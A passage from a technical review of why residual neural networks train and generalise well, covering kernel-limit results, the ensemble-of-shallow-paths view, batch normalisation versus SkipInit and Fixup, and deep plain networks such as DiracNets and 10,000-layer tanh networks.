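With L = 100 and α = 0.01, the branches contribute about 0.02 to the kernel. Training the last layer adds the squared length of the final signal, (1 + α²)^L, or about 1.01. The branches then make up only about 2% of the kernel, and their share goes to zero as L grows. If the last layer is not trained, Huang and colleagues' rescaling divides by the 0.02, and the small nonlinear part becomes the whole kernel.

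When α = 1/√L, both contributions keep a fixed share because α²L stays at 1, so the proof that the kernel becomes linear covers only branches that shrink faster than 1/√L. The more useful scale is therefore 1/√L, which Huang and colleagues tested in experiments but left out of their theorem because the formula was too complicated.

For convolutional networks, the limit for α = 1/L is a two-layer convolutional network, even when the last layer is untrained. Barzilai and colleagues note that this limit can produce only a very limited set of functions. They recommend α = 1 for convolutional networks, although this setting makes Belfer and colleagues' fully connected kernels spiky.

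They found two advantages of shortcuts at finite depth with ordinary convolutions. One is a lower condition number, which sets how many steps gradient descent needs. They studied the simpler kernel that describes training only the last layer. Its condition number grows without limit as layers are added, with or without shortcuts, but it was clearly lower with shortcuts at every depth they plotted. They also proved that shortcuts reduce a close lower bound on the condition number once the network has more than about two layers. This is a kernel argument for the optimisation view, since it concerns how fast a network can fit its training data.

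The other advantage is that residual kernels give more weight to patterns among nearby pixels. A function that varies rapidly across a few neighbouring pixels has a larger eigenvalue than an equally rapid one spread over distant pixels, so the network learns it sooner. Shortcuts strengthen this preference. Barzilai and colleagues also checked eight-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the outputs of those with shortcuts depended more on pixels at the centre of their receptive field. Objects in photographs consist largely of local patterns, so the preference may help on new images, but the researchers did not measure how much test accuracy it adds.

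### Smoother curves between the training points

Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, compared networks of the same finite depth. Their theory assumes that every layer is trained. They also proved that the kernel of their residual network stays fixed during training as the width goes to infinity, a step they say was missing from Huang and colleagues' paper.

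They first bounded the steepest slope that each trained network can have. The bound for the residual network is smaller than the one for the plain network when

α ≤ (3^(1−1/L) − 1)/9

The threshold is 0.12 at three layers and 0.16 at five, so α = 0.1 is small enough for any network of three or more layers. The bounds are upper limits on the slope and may be far above the real slopes. With α = 1, the residual network's bound is much larger than the plain network's, yet the residual network's curves were still smoother.

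They then used kernel regression to draw curves through a few training points on a circle, and measured how sharply each curve bends. Going from 5 to 15 layers made the plain kernel's curve rougher, but had only a moderate effect on the residual kernel with α = 1 and almost none with α = 0.1. They got similar curves from ordinary networks with five layers of 500 units, trained one example at a time with standard optimisers and without the special scaling of the theory. The networks with α = 0.1 were much smoother than the plain ones, while those with α = 1 were similar to the plain ones, though somewhat smoother with one of the two optimisers.

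This is some of the better evidence that a kernel result can carry over to ordinary training. But the curves have one input dimension, and a smoother curve predicts new points better only if the true relationship is also smooth. Belfer and colleagues add that the two kernels contain functions of the same smoothness, and that Tirer and colleagues' residual curves, seen up close, are smooth only in pieces. Shortcuts with small branches favour smoother functions from the shared set, but it is unknown how much this matters for photographs.

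### The reviewers' objections

Four referees reviewed the paper by Huang and colleagues for NeurIPS, and their reviews are public. Several of their objections have since been at least partly answered.

One referee objected that practical residual networks use convolutions. The objection has proved strong, because Barzilai and colleagues showed that the residual limit is nearly useless for convolutional networks. The result for plain networks carries over better, since Xiao and colleagues found that deep plain convolutional networks have almost the same kernel as fully connected ones.

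Another referee saw no reason to study infinite depth when the best image classifiers have between 50 and a few hundred layers, and wanted to see the exact depth at which the plain kernel gets worse. Belfer and colleagues' figures partly address this. At 25 layers the plain kernel's accuracy had already fallen from 58.3% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.4% to 48.8% on SVHN. The plain kernel therefore starts to get worse at depths that engineers use, although the theorem is about infinite depth.

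A referee had also never seen a branch scaling factor like L^(−γ) in applied work. Huang and colleagues replied that the assumption is common, and the referee answered that being common didn't make it sensible. The original residual networks had no such factor, but Belfer and colleagues cite an argument that small starting weights or normalisation layers in effect shrink the branches of practical networks.

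The objection about infinite width is more serious, because there is direct evidence for it. Hayou and colleagues trained plain fully connected networks on MNIST with ordinary gradient descent and with the fixed-kernel version that the NTK describes. With starting weights on the critical line, both methods learned at 3 and 30 layers. At 300 layers, the fixed-kernel version stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance, while ordinary training still learned something. They counted any accuracy clearly above 10% as learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the 300-layer network was good. But it does show that a real plain network can escape the collapse of its kernel by changing its features during training.

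The largest remaining gap is batch normalisation, which Huang and colleagues left to future work. It bears on two of the referees' concerns, because all the 2015 networks used it and it affects the size of the branches. Their theorem therefore covers neither the plain nor the residual networks in the experiments it is meant to explain.

### Kernel and feature-learning results since 2022

Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* that the error of a wide residual network on new data converges to that of regression with its kernel. If training stops early, the network can learn at the best possible rate, provided the true function lies in the kernel's function space. If training continues until the network overfits the data, it cannot generalise well.

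The contrast with plain networks is less sharp than it first appears. Huang and colleagues compared kernels that all fitted the training data completely, and the residual ones still classified new images well. Lai and colleagues used a stricter standard, based on how the error falls as the training set grows. By that standard, even a residual kernel generalises poorly when it fits the training data completely, despite its shortcuts.

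*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) studies linear networks whose features change during training. These networks have no activation functions, so the merging of images in ReLU layers plays no part. For residual networks, the theory has a well-defined limit at infinite depth if the branch scale is proportional to 1/√L. In the accompanying experiments, the training curves changed less and less as layers were added, and the best learning rate hardly changed with depth. So 1/√L seems to be a natural scale even when the kernel changes during training, which supports one part of the kernel argument.

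*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) treats a residual network as a physical system that evolves in small time steps, one per layer. In its experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test accuracy of trained residual networks levelled off as layers were added. The kernel theory predicts this stability, but accuracy could also level off for other reasons, such as the network already doing about as well as its width and training data allow.

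### Networks that fit and networks that did not

The kernel argument is about networks that label all their training images correctly but fail on new ones. In the plain networks of He and colleagues, however, training error also rose with depth. In the runs by Li and colleagues, almost all of the 110-layer plain network's extra test error also appeared in its training error. A kernel that reaches zero training error at every depth cannot explain this training error.

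In theory, extra layers beyond a certain depth don't make a plain network train more slowly, because its limiting kernel has a condition number of 1 + n/3 for n training images. For pairs of very similar images, depth even makes training faster, because the spike in the kernel that spoils predictions for new images also makes the training images easier to tell apart. Suppose two training images are 0.1° apart and have different labels. With the one-layer kernel, their similarity is about 0.9997 and the condition number for the pair is about 7,200. With the plain kernel of 100 layers, the similarity is about 0.972 and the condition number is about 70, so gradient descent would need roughly a hundredth as many steps to learn the difference.

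One could defend the kernel argument through the learning rate, but this would support the optimisation view more than Huang and colleagues' account of generalisation, because a rate that is too high is a problem of optimisation. Before Huang and colleagues rescale it, the plain kernel grows in proportion to L, so the highest learning rate at which training is stable falls in proportion to 1/L. A 56-layer plain network would need a rate nearly three times lower than a 20-layer one, although batch normalisation changes the size of the kernel. Li and colleagues' 56-layer network did fit its training images badly at a rate of 0.1 and well at 0.01.

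The argument is more likely to explain plain networks that did fit their training data. Li and colleagues' 56-layer network at the lower learning rate fitted nearly all its training images but still did worse on new ones than the 20-layer network. The fully connected networks in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* are closer still to the theory. They all fitted their training data perfectly, and did best on new data at 3 layers without shortcuts and at about 21 with them. Belfer and colleagues' formula is consistent with the best depth being greater with shortcuts, because a kernel with unscaled shortcuts also becomes spiky, but more slowly. It doesn't explain the size of the difference, since the residual kernel becomes spiky about half as fast in the formula, while the best depth was about seven times greater.

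## The view that a deep residual network behaves like many shallow ones

In the kernel argument, a very deep residual network with weak branches behaves like a network with a single layer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie had reached a related idea four years earlier, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), by removing layers from trained image classifiers. They proposed that a residual network is a collection of many networks of different lengths, and that the short ones do almost all of the learning. An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which usually cancels some of their mistakes. If a residual network works like this, extra layers mostly add networks to the ensemble, and no signal has to pass through every layer.

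### Eight paths through three blocks

Take three residual blocks with a branch scale of 1, and call their branches F₁, F₂ and F₃. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)))

In a residual network with three blocks, the signal can take the branch or the shortcut at each block, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One path skips all the branches, three go through one branch, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Veit and colleagues call this the unravelled view. A plain network with three layers has only one path, which goes through every layer.

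A network of L blocks has 2^L paths. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks and therefore 2^54 paths, or about 18 million billion. The number of paths through exactly k branches is the number of ways to get k heads in 54 coin tosses. The average path therefore goes through 27 branches, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

The unravelled view is only suggestive for the network's output, which is not a sum of eight separate path terms. F₃ receives the sum of what the earlier paths deliver, and the ReLU of a sum can differ from the sum of the ReLUs. For example, max(0, 3 − 2) is 1, but max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) is 3. The gradient does split exactly into eight terms. For a given image, each block has slope 1 + J, where J is the slope of its branch (in general a matrix). Backpropagation multiplies these slopes, and multiplying out (1 + J₁)(1 + J₂)(1 + J₃) gives eight products, one for each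 path.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on each other by damaging trained networks. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and, for comparison, a 15-layer plain network. The plain network had 128 channels in every layer so that they could remove any layer without a mismatch in size.

Removing any one layer from the plain network raised its error to about 90%, the same as random guessing. Removing any one branch from the residual network, with its shortcut left in place, made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image grid, where the error rose modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet behaved much the same.

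Veit and colleagues then removed several branches at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number removed. With ten of the 54 gone, the error was around 20%. They call this a slight drop in performance, but it is more than three times the intact network's 6.1%. With twenty gone, the network did very badly. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, even though it put later transformations before earlier ones and created paths that the network had never used in training. They took the smooth rise in error as a sign that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members.

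Each deletion destroys half of the remaining paths, mostly long ones. After ten deletions, 34% of the paths through five branches are intact, compared with 1.5% of those through 17 branches and 0.04% of those through 27. The network's resilience would make sense if it relied mainly on short paths.

### Which paths carry the gradient

To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues ran batches of images forward through the whole trained network. They then sent the gradient back along one random path at a time, through the branches of k blocks and the shortcuts of all the others. They did this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k increased.

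A short path carries more gradient than a long one, but there are far fewer short paths. Veit and colleagues multiplied the average gradient size for each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, or 10 to 34 layers. These make up only 0.45% of all the paths.

This multiplication gives the total only if the gradients from different paths point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, 1,000 of them would add up to only about 32 times the size of one. This would reduce the total from longer paths most, because there are more of them, so short paths dominate in either case.

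Veit and colleagues also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so the available paths went through 11.5 branches on average. This is close to stochastic depth, an existing training method. The network's test error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the network trained in full, a difference that is not statistically significant. Training evidently doesn't need the longest paths. But all 54 blocks were active at test time, so a network with only 23 blocks might not do as well.

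On this account, residual networks avoid rather than solve the problem of sending a gradient through a hundred layers, by giving the gradient shorter routes. The account is about why these networks can be trained, so it belongs with the optimisation view, whether or not they behave like ensembles. It doesn't explain why a path's gradient shrinks with every branch it passes through.

### How batch normalisation weakens the branches

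De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, pointed out that Veit and colleagues had not found why deep residual networks behave like shallow ones, and argued that the cause is batch normalisation. Their derivation follows the variance of the signal through an untrained network. Each branch has one layer of random weights with variance 2/width, applied after a ReLU. Let v_l be the variance of the signal entering block l, with v₁ = 1.

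Weights with this spread keep the signal's size steady, so without normalisation the branch's output has variance v_l, the same as the shortcut's. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

v_(l+1) = v_l + v_l = 2v_l

The variance doubles at every block, and after 54 blocks it has grown by a factor of 2^54.

With batch normalisation at the start of the branch, the signal entering the ReLU has variance 1 whatever the size of v_l. The branch's output then also has variance 1, and

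v_(l+1) = v_l + 1, so v_l = l

Batch normalisation divides the signal by √l to bring its variance from l down to 1. The branch then supplies only 1/(l + 1) of the variance that leaves the block, and the shortcut supplies the rest. A typical block's position l is proportional to the total number of blocks L, so batch normalisation shrinks the branches by a factor of order √L. In the last of 54 blocks, the factor is about 7.3 and the branch contributes less than 2% of the variance. Most blocks in a deep network therefore nearly copy their input at the start of training. De and Smith measured the variances in untrained networks and found that they grew in proportion to depth, as predicted.

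This growth of the shortcut's signal slows the shattering of gradients in the calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues, and it also accounts for the short paths. If each branch is weighted by its share of the variance, the average path in an untrained 54-block network goes through 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/55 ≈ 3.6 branches, compared with 27 if all paths counted equally. The mix of paths can change during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) describes a "dynamic ensemble" whose effective capacity changes mostly through the trainable scale in batch normalisation.

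### Training without normalisation

If small branches are what makes deep residual networks trainable, then shrinking the branches directly should work without any normalisation. De and Smith tested this with a method they call SkipInit, which removes batch normalisation and puts a trainable multiplier α at the end of each branch. They trained networks with twice the usual number of channels on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, trying many learning rates for each design. These are the best test accuracies:

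| Network in De and Smith | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| No normalisation, α starts at 1/√L | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalisation, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

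In the second row, a 100-layer network with shortcuts, full-strength branches and no normalisation did not train at any learning rate, so shortcuts alone are not enough. Dividing each block's output by √2 stops the signal from growing but leaves the branch as strong as the shortcut. That version trained poorly at 100 layers and not at all at 1,000, so keeping the signal's size steady is not enough either.

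De and Smith also tried three networks that kept some batch normalisation but arranged it so that it didn't shrink the branches relative to the shortcut. None trained at 1,000 layers, as the theory implies, but at 100 layers all three reached 94.1% to 94.6% accuracy. Small branches seem to be necessary at 1,000 layers, but a 100-layer network can train without them if it has normalisation somewhere.

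Batch normalisation's small accuracy advantage in the deeper networks comes mostly from better generalisation. At 100 and 1,000 layers, networks with SkipInit and networks with batch normalisation both reached a training loss of about 0.001, but test accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points lower with SkipInit.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, had already found a similar recipe by analyzing the first step of gradient descent. At the start of training, one step's changes to the different branches move the output in highly correlated directions, so their effects add up. For the whole output to change in proportion to the learning rate η, each of the L branches should change it by about η/L.

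In a branch that only multiplies its input by two weights, F(x) = a₂a₁x, the sensitivity of F to a₂ is a₁x. A training step therefore changes a₂ by about η × a₁x, which changes F by about η(a₁x)². For this change to equal η/L, a₁x must be about 1/√L, so Fixup multiplies the usual starting weights of the first layer by 1/√L. In a branch with m layers, it multiplies the starting weights of every layer but the last by L^(−1/(2m−2)), which is L^(−1/4) for three layers. Fixup also starts the last layer of each branch and the final classification layer at zero, and adds a few scalar biases and multipliers.

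Zhang and colleagues found that Fixup matched batch normalisation in test accuracy after one pass through the CIFAR-10 images, even at 10,000 layers. This shows only that training starts well. In full training of a 110-layer network, the test error was 7.24% with Fixup, 6.61% with batch normalisation and 7.78% with ordinary starting weights and no normalisation.

The difference between fitting and generalising is clearer on ImageNet. With 50 layers, Fixup had a lower training error than batch normalisation but a higher test error, 27.6% against 23.6%. When Zhang and colleagues trained on blends of pairs of images, a standard way to reduce overfitting, the test errors were 24.0% for Fixup and 23.3% for batch normalisation. De and Smith found a smaller difference with a revised 50-layer design. In batches of 256, batch normalisation, Fixup and SkipInit classified 75.0%, 74.8% and 74.9% of the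 test images correctly, and dropout raised Fixup to 75.8% and SkipInit to 75.6%. In batches of 4,096, batch normalisation did clearly better than Fixup and SkipInit without dropout.

The two groups disagree about which part of Fixup is needed. Zhang and colleagues found that the factor applied to the earlier layers was both necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks. In De and Smith's experience, either that factor or starting each branch's last layer at zero is sufficient in the revised residual design, because both make the branch small.

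### An expansion in powers of the branch scale

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, tried to turn the ensemble idea into a theorem. With two blocks and a branch scale α, the output is

x + αF₁(x) + αF₂(x + αF₁(x))

If α is small, the input to F₂ is only slightly different from x, so F₂ changes by about its slope F₂′(x) times the difference αF₁(x). The output is then approximately

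x + α[F₁(x) + F₂(x)] + α²F₂′(x)F₁(x)

The same steps for L blocks give the residual expansion theorem:

output = x + α Σ Fᵢ(x) + α² Σ Fⱼ′(x)Fᵢ(x) + terms in α³ and higher

The first sum runs over all the blocks and the second over all pairs with i before j. In the first-order term, each branch acts on the original input, unaffected by the others. The second-order term measures how much the output of one branch changes the output of a later one. It differs from the path Fⱼ(Fᵢ(x)) in the unravelled view because it replaces the later branch with a linear approximation.

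Dherin and Munn prove that the network's output contains more terms as depth grows, and they present this as a proof that adding depth is equivalent to enlarging an ensemble. The theorem holds for any smooth branches, trained or not, and it doesn't imply that any single term is a good classifier or that the terms make different mistakes.

The expansion is more useful for understanding the size of the output. At order k it has at least as many terms as there are ways to choose k of the L blocks, which adds up to at least 2^L terms over all orders. Dherin and Munn blame this growth for the instability of deep residual networks without normalisation, and propose scaling each residual branch by α = 1/L to cancel it. This makes the first-order term an average over the branches. In their experiments, however, α = 1/√L gave better accuracy.

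By their way of counting, 1/√L should still let the output grow enormously. The count assumes that all the terms point the same way, and with random starting weights they don't. Unrelated terms add up in proportion to the square root of their number, as in De and Smith's calculation. For 100 blocks whose terms each have size 1 before scaling, the totals are:

| Order | Number of terms | α = 1/L, terms aligned | α = 1/√L, terms aligned | α = 1/√L, terms unrelated |
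|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.16 | 162 | 0.40 |

When the terms are unrelated, scaling by 1/√L keeps every order at a moderate size, and the higher orders still contribute something. Scaling by 1/L would make unrelated terms ten times smaller at first order and a hundred times smaller at second order, so the network would start out as little more than its input and output layers. The kernel results also suggest that 1/√L is the more useful scale.

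Dherin and Munn trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and reported these test accuracies:

| Network in Dherin and Munn | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, α = 1 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| No normalisation, α = 1 | 85.2% | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, α = 1/L | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| No normalisation, α = 1/√L | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The 1,000-layer networks had half as many channels as the others because of memory limits, so the last column isn't strictly comparable. But even between 10 and 100 layers, accuracy rose only for α = 1/√L. With batch normalisation it fell by a percentage point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that depth just adds members to an ensemble. However, Dherin and Munn used a constant learning rate and no weight decay. De and Smith's networks, trained with a falling learning rate and weight decay,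 did improve between 16 and 100 layers.

Their last claim is that α controls complexity. They measured geometric complexity, the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its input, in networks of 16 blocks. With α = 0 the network could not fit its training data. As α increased towards 1/√16 = 0.25, the fit and the test accuracy improved, while the geometric complexity first rose and then fell. Above 0.25, training diverged. Dherin and Munn conclude that a larger α gives a network more capacity and also steers it towards simpler functions. The theorem allows this, because the first-order effect of α on the complexity can be negative, but it doesn't predict the sign. They tested only one design at one depth, and the networks with larger α also fitted their training data better, which could by itself explain the higher accuracy.

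### Paths that share weights

The members of an ordinary ensemble are trained separately, and averaging helps because their errors partly cancel. If M models have errors of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c, the variance of their average is

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/M)

With c = 0.5, even a billion models can only halve the variance. The paths of a residual network overlap heavily. Each branch lies on half of the 2^54 paths, and two random paths share 13.5 branches on average, half of the 27 on an average path. Dherin and Munn acknowledge that, because the paths share parameters, they are not an ensemble in the usual sense.

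The number of paths also seems to matter little. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compared the 110-layer residual network with much shallower ones that had several parallel branches in each block and roughly the same number of weights. A 14-layer network with ten branches per block had a CIFAR-10 test error of 6.42%, against 6.37% for the 110-layer network in its revised form. An 8-layer network with 23 branches per block had an error of 7.37%. The paper presents these results as support for the ensemble view, and they are good evidence that these networks don't need 110 layers in sequence. But if a path takes either the shortcut or one of the ten branches at each of six blocks, the 14-layer network has only 11⁶ paths, or about 1.8 million. The 110-layer network has about ten billion times as many, but its test error is only 0.05 percentage points lower.

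Another explanation of the deletion experiments treats a residual network as a single deep network. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, asked how a layer inside one of the supposed subnetworks could still work when its input changes. They suggested that all the blocks working at one grid size estimate the same set of features, and that each block refines the estimate a little. Deleting a block then leaves a slightly rougher estimate, and swapping two blocks changes the order of the refinements. A plain layer computes new features, so deleting it gives the next layer a kind of input it was not trained on.

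Greff and colleagues tested the idea on a 50-layer ImageNet network. In the first three of its four stages, the difference between a block's output and the stage's final output averaged close to zero over 5,000 images, and its spread shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence, because the difference is the sum of the outputs of the remaining branches, and fewer branches remain towards the end of any stage.

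De and Smith's analysis allows an even simpler interpretation. If a branch supplies a few per cent of the signal's variance, removing it changes little, whether or not the network resembles an ensemble. The deletion experiments show that the trained network has redundancy, but they cannot show why training succeeded, because they all began with a network that had already been trained. The gradient measurements and SkipInit are better evidence about training, and they support the view that small branches and short routes for the gradient are important.

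### Recent evidence from language models

Large language models also use residual connections, and two studies from 2026 reach conclusions that at first seem opposed. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models of many sizes. The depth-dependent part of the loss fell as 1/L^(1.2 ± 0.3), where L is the depth, so roughly in proportion to 1/L.

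Liu and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Suppose each of L layers makes a small independent error of size 1/L. The errors add up to about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls like 1/L as depth increases. In the models they examined, most middle layers changed the signal by similar small amounts, and consecutive changes were only weakly correlated. When small residual networks were trained to imitate a deeper network with unrelated random layers, the loss also fell as a power of depth with an exponent near 1. When all the layers of the imitated network were identical, the exponent reached 3 after long training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The averaging they describe is over L layers, not 2^L paths, so it corresponds to the first-order term in Dherin and Munn's expansion.

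Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much the layers depend on each other. For two layers, they compared what the later layer adds to the signal with and without the earlier one. Dherin and Munn's second-order term approximates this difference. For larger groups, Kim and Lim subtracted everything smaller groups could explain and divided the size of the remainder by the size of the last layer's contribution.

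In a language model with 6.9 billion weights, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Removing the part that needs three layers together multiplied the model's perplexity by 809, while a random change of the same size doubled it. Removing the joint part always did more damage than the random change across seven models and five group sizes, though in one model the difference was small.

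The two studies don't contradict each other, because errors can still average out across layers that use each other's results. But Kim and Lim's results are strong evidence against the stronger claim that a trained residual network is a set of nearly independent shallow ones. They studied groups of up to six adjacent layers in language models, and the same numbers may not hold for image classifiers with batch normalisation.

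### The generalisation gap

When a residual network fits all its training images, the gap between its training and test error equals its test error, so lowering the test error narrows the gap. Averaging lowers test error by reducing variance, the part of the error that depends on the particular training set. If deeper residual networks are larger ensembles, their variance should fall with depth, which would explain why the gap narrowed with depth in Li and colleagues' residual networks.

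Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured variance directly. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each half, and repeated this for three random splits. Variance is the average squared difference between a network's output and the mean output over different training sets. The squared bias is the squared error of that mean output, and the two add up to the total squared error on new images.

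In residual networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers, bias fell as depth increased and variance rose slightly, by around 0.01. Total error usually fell because the bias changed more. A growing ensemble should behave differently, because averaging more models of the same kind reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. The fall in bias means the deeper networks were learning something that the shallower ones systematically missed.

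Yang and colleagues trained on only 25,000 images at a time, went no deeper than 50 layers, and used squared error instead of the usual classification loss. At large widths, the 50-layer network had a slightly higher bias than the others, which they attributed to difficulty training it. Their depth comparison included no plain networks, so it doesn't show whether a residual network has lower variance than a plain one of the same depth that fits its training images equally well.

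## Whether deep plain networks can match residual ones

Researchers can test directly what shortcuts contribute by building a deep plain network that trains well and comparing it with a residual network of the same depth. If better initialisation or a better optimiser lets the plain network reach the same test error, shortcuts only help with training. If the plain network fits its training images equally well but does worse on new ones, shortcuts also help with generalisation. Several groups have tried this since 2017, each making the plain network easier to train in a different way.

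### An identity inside the weights

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2017), in *DiracNets*, moved the identity from the wiring into the weights. An ordinary convolutional layer computes σ(Wx), where σ stands for batch normalisation and the ReLU. In a DiracNet, the layer's weights are the sum

a · I + b · W

where I is a fixed filter that copies each channel, W holds the trainable weights (with each filter scaled to length 1), and a and b are trainable numbers, one of each per channel. Since a starts at 1 and b at 0.1, each layer initially combines a copy of its input with a small random change. After training, the sum collapses into a single set of weights, which leaves an ordinary chain of convolutions and ReLUs.

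On CIFAR-10, DiracNets and ordinary plain networks were equally accurate at 10 and 16 layers. At 34 layers, the DiracNet reached 92.8% and the ordinary plain network 91.2%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 88% at 52 layers. At 100 layers it reached only 40% on both training and test images, so it had failed to fit the training data. The 100-layer DiracNet reached 92.4% on the test images.

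The best-known result in the paper is that a wide 28-layer DiracNet matched a residual network of 1,001 layers:

| Network in Zagoruyko and Komodakis | Layers | Weights | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiracNet | 28 | 9.1 million | 5.16% | 23.44% |
| DiracNet, twice as wide | 28 | 36.5 million | 4.75% | 21.54% |
| Residual | 1,001 | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
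| Wide residual | 28 | 36.5 million | 4.00% | 19.25% |

The wide DiracNet has 3.6 times as many weights as the 1,001-layer network, which partly explains the match. Its error is 0.75 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points higher on CIFAR-100 than that of a residual network with the same depth and number of weights.

On ImageNet the two designs were closer. At 18 layers, the top-1 error was 30.37% for the DiracNet and 29.62% for its residual counterpart, and at 34 layers it was 27.79% and 27.17%. The extra depth therefore helped the DiracNet about as much as the residual network, whereas He and colleagues' plain networks got worse from 18 to 34 layers. The training curves of the two designs were also very similar, so there was little sign of a fitting problem. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suspected that the DiracNets' larger deficit on CIFAR came from weaker regularisation, which would make it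 part of the generalisation gap, but they didn't report the training errors needed to check this.

### Whether a hidden identity is a shortcut

Leaving out the scaling numbers, a DiracNet layer computes

y = σ(x + Wx)

and a residual block with one layer computes

y = x + σ(Wx)

The two differ only in the position of σ. The residual block passes x to the next block unchanged, while the DiracNet applies σ to x at every layer, so every path from input to output goes through all the ReLUs.

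A DiracNet has no shortcuts in its wiring, especially after training, when the identity has been merged into the filters, but it starts training as if it had one around every layer. Each of Yu and Tomasi's plain networks computed exactly the same function as a corresponding residual network, which shows how small the difference between the two kinds can be.

On the optimisation view, the identity in a DiracNet's weights should count as a shortcut, because it gives gradient descent much the same easy start. DiracNets are therefore further evidence that the identity helps training, and they don't show that a deep plain network can do without it. On the ensemble view, residual networks do well because they combine paths of many depths. A DiracNet has no such mixture, yet it comes within about 0.7 points of a residual network on ImageNet. The missing paths can't add much more than that at 34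 layers, although they could matter more in deeper networks.

### Plain networks of 10,000 layers

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* describes plain convolutional networks with tanh units, no identity in their weights and no batch normalisation. They start on the critical line, where the average squared stretch per layer is 1. A layer can meet this condition and still stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, it could multiply half of all directions by 1.38 and the other half by 0.32. After a few dozen layers like this, some differences between images would be enormous and others would have vanished.

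Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that the whole network stretches every direction by about the same amount. Orthogonal weight matrices help achieve it because they rotate a signal without stretching it. Tanh units also help because they hardly distort small signals. ReLU networks can't achieve it even with orthogonal weights. On the MNIST digits, a 4,000-layer network with orthogonal starting weights reached 95% test accuracy after about 7 passes through the data. With Gaussian starting weights of the same variance, accuracy was still below 60% after about 60 passes.

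The first CIFAR-10 experiments used orthogonal filters with weights spread over every position in the filter. The plain networks reached 100% training accuracy at every depth tested from 32 layers up, except 8,192 layers, where the researchers stopped training early. But test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. The deeper networks therefore did worse because they generalised less well, not because they failed to fit the training data. According to the theory, the networks lose spatial detail because they average over neighbouring positions.

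Setting every starting weight to zero except those at the centre of each filter removes the averaging, because each layer then begins by treating every position in the image separately. Started this way, networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers all learned in about the same number of passes through the training data, and the 10,000-layer network reached 82% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST.

The 82% on CIFAR-10 is more than ten points below the accuracy of He and colleagues' 110-layer residual network, but the gap doesn't measure how much shortcuts help. The 10,000-layer network shrank the image grid to 8 × 8 in its first few layers to save computation, and it was trained without lowering the learning rate. A 50-layer plain network without the early shrinking reached 89.9%, about the best result known for tanh networks at the time. The 10,000-layer result does show that plain networks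 this deep can be trained, but the extra depth didn't help, since test accuracy levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers. The researchers concluded that shortcuts and batch normalisation probably give networks a better set of functions to learn from, besides making them easier to train.

### Deep Kernel Shaping

The critical line fixes the behaviour of a single layer without regard to the number of layers. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, started from the whole network. They considered the function that turns the correlation between two inputs into the correlation between their outputs, and looked for activation functions that keep it close to a straight line at the chosen depth. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, works like this in a plain network:

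1. Leave out batch normalisation and set all biases to zero. Give each filter random orthogonal weights at its centre and zeros elsewhere.
2. Choose a number ζ a little above 1, usually 1.5. This will be the slope of the whole network's correlation function at a correlation of 1.
3. Calculate the slope for each layer. The slopes of successive layers multiply, so each of L layers needs ζ^(1/L), which is 1.004 for 100 layers.
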